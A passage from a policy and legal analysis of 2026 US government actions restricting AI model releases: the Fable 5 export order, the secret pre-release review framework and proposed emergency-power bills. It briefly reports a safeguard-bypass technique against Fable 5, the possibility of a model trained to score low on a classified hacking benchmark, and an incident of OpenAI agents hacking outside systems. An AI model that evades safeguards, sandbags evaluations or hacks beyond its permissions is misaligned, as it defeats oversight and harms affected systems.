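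Both provisions also apply only if there is an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology when a foreigner inspects something that "reveals" it, or when the company exchanges it with a foreigner orally or in writing. Fable 5 users see the model's answers, not its weights or code. BIS has previously said that being able to access technology does not by itself count as a release.

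Commerce could argue that access reveals the technology indirectly, through distillation, in which someone trains another model on a very large number of the original model's answers. The argument is awkward for Anthropic, which has repeatedly accused Chinese labs of distilling its models. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

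Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a model's answers are themselves technology if they help someone develop controlled items such as hacking tools. That would avoid the problem of release, because the user does receive the answer. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models without identifying any dangerous kinds of answers or the controlled items they would help develop.

The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, and much weaker for ordinary foreign customers, who made up most of the people it targeted. Rozenshtein also points out that barring the employees could have been counterproductive, since some of them might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

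### What a court could still decide

The U.S. Code exempts nearly everything officials do under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. A judge therefore cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to set aside an is-informed letter as arbitrary and capricious, which was one of the grounds on which Judge Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation. BIS also does not have to explain its decisions as fully as other agencies do.

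The exemption has some justification, because a company that could delay an export order in court for a year might make its sales before losing the case. But in 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, called a similar exemption in the previous export law "unnecessary" and urged Congress to repeal it. The Conference thought courts could review export decisions under ordinary standards if the process limited the burden on foreign policy and national security. Congress still included the exemption in the 2018 Act.

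A company can still argue that officials exceeded their authority under the Act, but it has to show an extreme and obvious error. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused a preliminary injunction to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The company argued that the Act did not allow blacklisting for human rights abuses, but the court found that any mistake in Commerce's reading was not clear enough.

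A lab challenging an order like Lutnick's would have a better case, because it could cite BIS's own opinions. It could also point out that Section 4817 forbids controls on anything IEEPA exempts, including informational materials. A judge might still decide that these questions are too new for the government's error to be obvious.

Constitutional claims also remain. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a fired CIA employee could not challenge his dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act but could still challenge it on constitutional grounds, because Congress had not clearly ruled that out. Anthropic could have argued that it was entitled to a hearing, or that officials were retaliating for its speech. Retaliation would have been harder to show this time, because the government could point to the Amazon report as an alternative explanation.

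Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American startup that makes litigation software, sued after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. The company filed in Washington on June 23, claiming that the order exceeded the authority granted by both the export control law and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported the company's argument that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models.

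Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Courts normally dismiss challenges to withdrawn orders, but they make an exception if the government might do the same thing again. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List even though the FBI had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. Legion could make a similar argument, since Commerce has not disclaimed the power it used.

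HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by cooperating than by suing. The timing supports this, since Anthropic got its models back in 18 days, while the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on the Section 4713 designation. But if every lab cooperates, courts may never decide whether access to a model is an export, and the government can keep using the threat.

### The risk and the repair

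Anthropic supported its claim that the weakness was minor by giving the same task to other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could have checked. If the result is right, taking Fable 5 offline denied foreign hackers little that they could not get from other models, including a Chinese one.

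In the government's more alarming version, reported by Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, a broad failure of the safeguards would have been dangerous. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no such abilities, and no public evidence contradicts it.

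Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, helps explain why the two sides disagreed about the same findings. Anthropic was asking how much the technique added to what hackers could already do. A government can instead restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whether or not other models have it too. Hoefer defends the second approach, arguing that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, especially when the order is easy to reverse, but a weaker reason to keep a model offline for 18 days if the ability has already spread.

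Anthropic fixed the weakness by training a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the unit agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is reassuring about the fix, but it makes the original order harder to justify, because officials had considered it too dangerous to leave the old safeguards in place.

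The order therefore led to a tested fix for one weakness, probably faster than Anthropic would have made it on its own. It also took both models away from people who were using them to defend computer systems. The benefit may have been small compared with this harm, but it is hard to be sure without the government's evidence.

### A permanent power with unclear limits

The power behind the order is more durable than the others the government has used against Anthropic. The 2018 Act has no expiry date and does not require a declared emergency, and courts have little power to review orders under it. But applying it to hosted models depends on a reading of "export" that no court has approved. Policy can also change quickly while the law stays the same. In May 2025 the administration dropped the control on model weights as a burden on innovation, and 13 months later it put two models under worldwide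 control.

The order's effect on Americans may not last either. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If labs can sort customers by nationality, they could respond to the next letter by cutting off only foreigners. The government could then no longer use export law to withdraw a model from everyone.

A lab could not have known beforehand that it needed a license. BIS's published opinions suggested that it did not, and Lutnick's letter contained no threshold that another lab could apply to its own models. The Cato Institute (2026) noted that a few scholars had predicted such a use of export law, but that the prospect had not shaped the labs' decisions.

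Mayer Brown points to a clearer option that BIS had, a temporary category on the control list for items that officials have not yet classified. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains AI to recognize objects in satellite images, and published a technical description that any developer could check. When a Republican congressman asked about BIS's policies at the House hearing, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

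The government's treatment of other labs is hard to reconcile with its stated concern. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15 that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. One possible reason is that Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a failure of Fable 5's safeguards could have done more harm than a failure of a rival's. But the failure officials knew about involved abilities that weaker models also had.

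Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that same month, but that was a request, while Anthropic's order was binding.

Anthropic also did not know what would end the order. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said on June 12 that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. Anthropic could not do that for the government. The House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the order and who would decide. When he lifted it on June 30, he referred only to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business could not determine which changes had persuaded him (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

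By then Anthropic had fixed the reported weakness and made several broader promises, including to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to provide computing power for government research. Like ZTE in 2018, it had worked out the terms for lifting the penalty after the penalty began. Another lab that received such a letter could copy the technical fix, but it would have to guess how many of the other promises the government would require.

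## Voluntary review backed by the threat of an order

Ten days before the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its models, President Trump signed an executive order inviting labs to show the government their most capable models before release. The order allows any lab to decline. But in late June OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request and launched the model publicly only after they approved.

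### What happens to a developer that declines?

A review scheme is voluntary if a developer that declines to take part loses only the benefits the scheme offers. Government organic certification is voluntary in this sense, because a farmer who skips it can't label vegetables organic but can still sell them.

Officials make a voluntary review coercive if they use some other power to punish developers who decline it, or credibly threaten to do so. Around 1960, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban a book, but it thanked the distributors in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship, because people "do not lightly disregard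 public officers' thinly veiled threats".

De facto licensing means that developers seek government approval before releasing a model even though no law requires it. It often occurs alongside government coercion, but each can occur without the other. If officials used threats to get a lab's test results but let it release the model whenever it liked, they would be coercing the lab without licensing it. If labs waited for approval only because banks and hospitals refused to buy unreviewed models, that would be de facto licensing without government coercion.

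An agency that buys only reviewed models is a harder case. Any customer can set conditions for its own purchases, so an agency that buys from another lab instead is not coercing anyone. That would change if officials also threatened the first lab's contracts with agencies that did not need the review.

The government already had a scheme that seems voluntary by this test. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The accounting firm EY noted that several other leading developers signed agreements with CAISI only on May 5, 2026. The government is not known to have punished any of them for waiting.

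### The June 2 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after officials argued for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

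In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

Press reports usually describe the 30 days as the period before public release, but under the order they come before release to the trusted partners. The order does not limit how long those partners then have "early access", so a lab could follow it exactly and still wait much longer than 30 days to release to the public.

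Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licenses. Just Security points out that Trump would have needed a statute to require preclearance and invoked none. It expected courts to quickly block any attempt.

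The disclaimer gives labs little protection, though. It limits only what officials can do under that section, and the order elsewhere preserves all of departments' powers under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a lab could not sue the government for ignoring the disclaimer.

The benchmark may be the most useful part of the order. The computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 reporting rule was clear, but it was a weak measure of what a model can do. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers a government test of dangerous abilities a sturdier basis for review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that labs can stay under a computing threshold by using more efficient methods, or can greatly improve a model afterwards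 with cheap additional training. The drawback of a secret test is that a lab cannot know how a model will score while planning the training run.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. On June 24 he spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it.

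OpenAI complied on June 26 with a preview for around 20 companies. It had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The government's later description of its own records supports Axios' account of the approvals. It lists emails to labs, the first from June 25, about which partners officials had cleared.

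A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's test results make this believable. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one benchmark of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But Sol did not produce a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself, and OpenAI rated it below its own "critical" level of cyber risk.

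The administration approved a broad launch on July 7, a source confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said OpenAI made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026).

Because OpenAI agreed, its case can't directly show what would have happened if it had refused. OpenAI said it accepted the limits as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected a refusal to keep the model from the public for longer. It had a recent example in Anthropic, which had received a binding order after officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 and it left the model online.

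The two situations differed, however, because officials had a report of a specific weakness in Fable 5, which was already in public use. They might not have acted against a lab that declined to show them a model with no reported weakness. OpenAI had also started cooperating before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, so fear of an export order cannot explain all of its cooperation. But that fear probably helps explain why OpenAI accepted a limit it openly disliked. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

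### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials reviewed it at the White House with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

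The public knows the contents only from people who attended or heard about these meetings. The table compares the order with the August 4 account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Question | Executive order, June 2 | Framework, as Axios reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
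| Who reviews them? | The NSA's director determines which models are covered | Officials from several offices |
| What protects the model during review? | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on access by employees |
| What about open models? | No separate treatment | Excluded, with no restrictions once a developer has released them |

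If this account is right, the framework may cover more dangers than the order does. The order's definition depends on hacking ability, while "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. But the phrase may be loose shorthand for the same classified threshold, which would make it less vague to the labs that have seen the threshold.

The White House gave little explanation for keeping the framework private. Trump had ordered agencies to classify the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, an official replied that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

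Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on August 7 for the framework, the legal authority behind it, and the names of the trusted partners. The group sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes for the group that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

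On October 30 the government answered that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's list of these records. The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. The government withheld it on the grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege for internal government advice.

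Two of these grounds look doubtful, at least for the whole document. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but the White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or classified only parts of it. The privilege for internal advice normally protects drafts and discussions, so it is hard to apply to a finished document that officials had gone over with outside companies. The government may instead be relying on a related privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments.

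The government also identified only one record about its legal authority, a draft executive order from May 24, and withheld that too. Since Trump cited no specific AI statute in the final order, the draft probably would not reveal a power to require approval. But it might show whether government lawyers had considered how far officials could go in pressing a lab that declined.

### Settled practice or case-by-case bargaining?

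In June and July the government dealt with each lab differently. It imposed a binding order on Anthropic after release and made a request to OpenAI before release. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch (Fortune, 2026). These differences fit Axios's description of companies and officials negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time". They do not prove favoritism, because the models had different abilities and officials were still writing the framework.

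Twenty-eight of the withheld records identify partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. All are emails to labs except for one Commerce Department letter. They run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were still approving partners almost seven weeks after they finished the framework. The government stated that it took the names from confidential customer lists that labs had submitted. This suggests that labs routinely propose customers and officials reply with the ones they accept.

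Such a routine could still involve a lot of bargaining. The government's list doesn't show when each lab submitted its model, how long officials took, what changes they asked for or whether any lab launched without waiting. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the releases from August to December followed common rules. The list supports only the conclusion that the selection of early users continued after the GPT-5.6 episode, at least until mid-September.

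### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step created a license. But he argues that the order, the export controls, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other lab.

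In *The Many Open Questions*, the October analysis in Lawfare, Conner (2026) used the same label and asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether labs may share models with foreign governments. Conner wrote both pieces, so they are not independent opinions. But Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes regulation, also called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Thierer expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules.

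Conner worries most about abuse. An administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also hold up one lab's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested go ahead. Conner presents these as hypothetical, and he accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But under the current secrecy, outsiders would have trouble telling whether either kind of abuse had happened.

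The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that it has only responded to much more capable models, not become stricter with the industry. There is a good argument for this view. A city can condemn a dangerous building whether or not the owner accepted a voluntary inspection, and that power doesn't make the inspection mandatory. Similarly, if the Commerce Department uses export controls against a dangerous model, it is responding to the danger, and a lab with a safe model risks nothing by declining review.

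That argument works only if a lab can tell an unsafe model from an unreviewed one. The owner of the building can read the safety code, but a lab that declines review cannot read the classified threshold unless officials share it, so it cannot know whether an order would follow. It also cannot count on quick help from a court, because Congress allows little judicial review of export orders. If a lab accepts a request, a judge would normally have nothing to block, even if courts would stop a formal permit system, as Just Security is confident they would.

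Conner's label of de facto licensing seems right for the release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI wanted to launch, waited for approval and launched when it came. Whether the label still describes the whole system depends on what labs did in the fall. If some launched covered models without waiting and suffered no consequences, the scheme became much more voluntary than it was in June.

### What secrecy does to safety oversight

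Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If a lab knew the exact questions in the NSA's benchmark, it could train a model to do badly on them while keeping the model's hacking abilities. Publishing the questions could also show foreign governments which attack methods American officials fear most. Even the names of trusted partners might help hackers steal access to an unreleased model.

These reasons do not require officials to hide how long a review takes, what the possible outcomes are or how to appeal. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and compares it with export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules while keeping its own code-breaking methods classified, so a software company could decide which product to build for foreign customers without knowing how the NSA broke codes.

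Without something similar for AI, a lab cannot design a model to meet the criteria. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to train a programming model on thousands of examples of software flaws. The extra training would make the model better at repairing code, but might also push it over the threshold and delay its launch by weeks. A lab that has seen the criteria can weigh the benefit against the delay, but one that hasn't would have to guess, and might leave out training that would have helped defenders.

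This uncertainty probably hurts smaller companies most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft, while companies not invited to the August meeting did not learn what was in it. The effect on developers of open models is less clear. Being excluded lets them avoid the review, but Nolan reports a worry that it could push customers toward "government-approved" closed models.

Outsiders also cannot check whether the tests are sound. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter, reported it. If a government test missed an important weakness, independent researchers could not point it out before people relied on the result.

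Groups that often disagree about regulation have jointly demanded publication. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) in September.

Secret approval can also come with conditions that nobody else sees. Altman's "many changes" may all have been sensible, such as stronger filters against hacking requests, but another lab preparing a release would need to know which changes officials had insisted on and which OpenAI had chosen. Conner fears that officials could also demand changes to a model's political answers in return for approval. No public evidence shows that they have done so, but a lab waiting to launch a product worth billions would have a strong incentive to agree and say nothing.

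De Mooy would also set a maximum review period, after which the lab could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. That would protect labs from open-ended delay and give officials a reason to start serious testing early, since they could no longer get more time just by asking.

### What early access gives evaluators

If evaluators find a way around a model's safeguards before release, the lab can fix the flaw before anyone depends on the model. This is far less disruptive than withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. Government testers may also know things about foreign hackers' methods that a lab's own staff do not. However, testing before release can miss weaknesses. Fable 5 had one even after two governments had helped test its safeguards.

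Early access for trusted partners has a different purpose. It lets companies that run important systems find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have the same model. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, doubts that this will work as well as hoped. Flaws are often easier to find than to repair, and open-source projects and poorly funded operators of critical infrastructure struggle to install repairs. For example, a hospital that takes three months to update its systems gains little from two weeks' notice.

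Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This makes the results more relevant, since evaluators test nearly the same product that the public will use. But it leaves less time to fix serious problems, and the limits on employees' access start late, when a lab may already have used the model internally for months. The delay matters because, as Nolan notes, OpenAI's agents had recently hacked outside systems in an incident that involved an unreleased model.

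Much of this testing could happen without officials deciding when a model is released. The James Madison Institute supports a proposal for labs to show CAISI any models with new abilities a few weeks before launch, which would need no new law. The institute warns that a power to approve models would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. But under a purely voluntary arrangement, a lab racing a rival has a reason to shorten or skip the tests. Some government pressure might therefore improve safety, as long as it pushes labs to allow thorough testing and not to accept whatever officials ask for.

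The framework also leaves out open-weight models, for which review before release could matter most. A lab can add safeguards to a hosted model after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it cannot recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them. Including American open models would not have solved the whole problem, because some of the most capable open models come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have little reason to give the NSA early access.

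## Flexibility, arbitrariness and what a statute could add

Under the unpublished framework, officials can decide on releases case by case. Whether they need that much freedom depends on how suddenly models become dangerous and whether a law could limit officials without slowing them down. Other industries have had such laws for decades, and in July 2026 members of Congress introduced two such bills for AI.

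### The case for flexible powers

A defender of broad executive powers could argue from four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities can appear within weeks.
2. Congress cannot legislate that quickly.
3. Some of the evidence has to stay secret.
4. A delay may allow damage that nobody can undo.

Recent events support the claim about speed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April, and by late June OpenAI had a model that competed with it on one test of exploiting software flaws. These abilities may have surprised the labs less than the public, because labs test their models during training. OpenAI had also shown GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before release, which was enough time to apply a rule if one had existed. But the weakness in Fable 5 surprised its developer, even after two governments had helped test the safeguards. Officials therefore need a way to act on dangers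 that nobody listed in advance. A law can provide this by defining the harm, such as an attack likely to kill dozens of people, without specifying which ability might cause it.

Congress is slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Duffy recounts that in February, four senators responded to the Anthropic dispute with a letter asking both sides to keep talking, which arrived as the talks were about to end.

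However, Congress doesn't have to legislate during each emergency. It can create an emergency power once and let officials use it for decades. It can also act quickly, as it did in 2008, when it passed a $700 billion bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury proposed it. The defender could reply that officials who believed in June that Fable 5 was dangerous couldn't use a law Congress hadn't passed. That is a fair defense of the first improvised order, but it gets weaker with each new order. Officials who can get what they want from old statutes also have little reason to ask Congress for a new one with limits.

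Secrecy is sometimes necessary. If the government learned from an intercepted message that foreign hackers planned to use a model, publishing the evidence would reveal the intercept. Courts already handle this by reading classified evidence in private and giving the company an unclassified summary. This is imperfect because a lab cannot correct a mistake in evidence it hasn't seen, and a judge may not notice a technical error. Officials could reduce the problem by showing the evidence to lab employees with security clearances. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain everything the government withheld in June. The known trigger for the order was research by Amazon, a private company, and Anthropic needed the details to fix the weakness.

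The premise about irreversible damage is the strongest. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, no order can bring them back. But a wrongful shutdown can also do permanent damage, for example if hackers break into a hospital while its security team is without the model it relies on. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised a similar concern about businesses that build their operations around a model.

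Some invented numbers show how the two risks compare. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of enabling a $10 billion attack if it stays online for ten more days. The expected loss is $200 million. If taking the model offline costs $10 million a day, a ten-day pause costs $100 million, so officials should pause it first and debate the decision afterwards. Now suppose that ten days of testing reduce the estimated chance to 0.2%. The expected loss over the next ten days falls to $20 million, and a second ten-day pause would cost five times that amount.

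The four premises therefore support letting officials act immediately, on evidence they have not finished checking, but they don't support an indefinite order. The reason for skipping the hearing no longer applies once there has been time to hold one.

### The case against

Critics of the present arrangement worry most about favoritism. Duffy quotes a senior defense official who told Axios, more than a week before the Pentagon's February deadline, that the department would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". An official who feels that way can do more damage with a vague power than with a precise one. Duffy also cites an observation by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that the government had not designated any Chinese AI company a supply chain risk. That comparison is weaker evidence of favoritism than it seems, since the Pentagon was presumably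 not running Chinese models on its classified networks.

No law can remove all discretion. Officials have to choose which dangers to pursue first, and two labs with similar models may have very different security. But a law can make officials write down the facts they relied on, which lets a judge or another lab compare cases. A dishonest official could still invent a reason, but a specific one is risky because somebody can check it. Under Secretary Michael's claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation lasted about a week once the company could answer it.

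Unpredictable powers may also discourage labs from telling the government about dangers. If a lab reports an alarming ability it found late in testing, officials may delay the model for an unknown period, so the lab may prefer to work on the problem quietly. There is little evidence that labs have withheld such findings, and they have other reasons to disclose them. Employees might leak a finding, and officials would probably treat a lab more harshly if they discovered it had hidden one. The government learned about the weakness in Fable 5 from Amazon, whose own models stayed on the market. Anthropic would have risked much more by reporting it.

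Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person files a report within ten days, which gives pilots a selfish reason to disclose their mistakes. A similar rule could protect labs from fines over problems they report promptly, while leaving officials free to restrict a model that is still dangerous.

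The remaining objection is that a power built on a contested reading may fail in court when the country most needs it. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported that Judge Lin has already rejected one such use as retaliation. Suppose a lab is about to publish the weights of a model that can help design a pandemic virus and refuses to wait. Export regulations generally do not cover technology and software that a developer makes freely available to the public, so a letter like the one Anthropic received would have a weak legal basis. If a judge blocked the letter for even one afternoon, the lab could publish the weights, and a later ruling could not undo the release.

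### Bad powers or careless use?

The government may have lost in California because officials were careless, not because the powers are defective. A good test is whether a careful official could have avoided the problem.

In the case of the supply chain designation, a careful secretary could have used ordinary procurement rules, or at least taken the steps that Judge Lin found missing. A secretary who wanted to exclude a real saboteur could take those steps and probably win in court. How far the definitions reach would still be disputed, but the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without testing their limits.

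The export order is different because more care would not have solved its main problems. One of the provisions Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on requires a public comment period, which would take far longer than an emergency allows. Careful drafting also could not give the Commerce Department clear authority over a sale between two Americans. The objection to using export law to stop a release is therefore about the power itself, however carefully officials use it.

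Officials might not mind this weakness, since an order can achieve its purpose before any court rules on it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. But an order can achieve its purpose that quickly only if the lab complies in the meantime, and a reckless lab is the least likely to comply.

### Emergency orders for aircraft, reactors and food

Regulators in several industries can issue an order that takes effect at once, but they have to justify it soon afterwards. The three powers below belong to the FAA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency best known for investigating crashes, reviews FAA orders.

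| Power | Trigger | Duration | Hearing | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA emergency order against a certificate holder, such as a pilot or airline | An emergency exists and air safety requires immediate effect | No fixed limit, but the safety board must decide the full appeal within 60 days | The holder has 48 hours to challenge the emergency finding, and the safety board has five days to answer | Federal appeals court |
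| NRC immediately effective order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or a violation was willful | Until the NRC lifts it | The company usually has 20 days to demand a hearing, and can ask sooner to suspend the order for lack of adequate evidence | The commission, then a federal appeals court |
| FDA order to stop distributing food | A reasonable probability that contaminated food, or food with an undeclared allergen, will cause serious harm or death | Until the FDA lifts it | The company gets a chance to recall the food voluntarily, then an informal hearing within two days of an order | Federal trial court |

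Congress added the five-day review of FAA emergencies in 2000, after pilots complained that the agency declared them too readily. The FAA's order stays in force during the review. If the same rule had covered the Fable 5 order of June 12, Anthropic could have asked an independent board by June 14 to review whether there was a real emergency, and it would have had an answer by June 19.

The FAA can also ground a type of aircraft. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 similar planes until their operators inspected them using an FAA-approved method. The agency approved a method on January 24, 18 days after the order. The controls on Fable 5 also lasted 18 days, but the airlines knew from the first day that an inspection would end the grounding.

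Existing safety powers have weaknesses too. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the plant stayed closed for two years. The closure was probably justified, but an AI model kept offline for two years would be obsolete by the time it returned. A rule for AI therefore needs a time limit on shutdowns more than the rules for reactors do.

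Airlines and nuclear plants already hold licenses, so their regulators know them well and have written standards to apply. But the FDA's power suggests that an emergency power can work without a licensing system, since a company needs no license to sell a new breakfast cereal.

A harder problem is that experts disagree much more about what makes a model dangerous than about the hazards the FAA and FDA handle. The FAA acted after a visible failure, and the FDA can test food for bacteria, whereas Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from the same findings about Fable 5. This disagreement makes mistakes more likely, which is a reason to hold a hearing early rather than skip it.

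### The bills before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road". In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

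On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving its own models days earlier. Neither bill had become law by early December. Both will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

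The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict models, with several safeguards, but has not drafted a bill. The table compares its suggestions with the texts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Proposal | Trigger | Duration | Hearing | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
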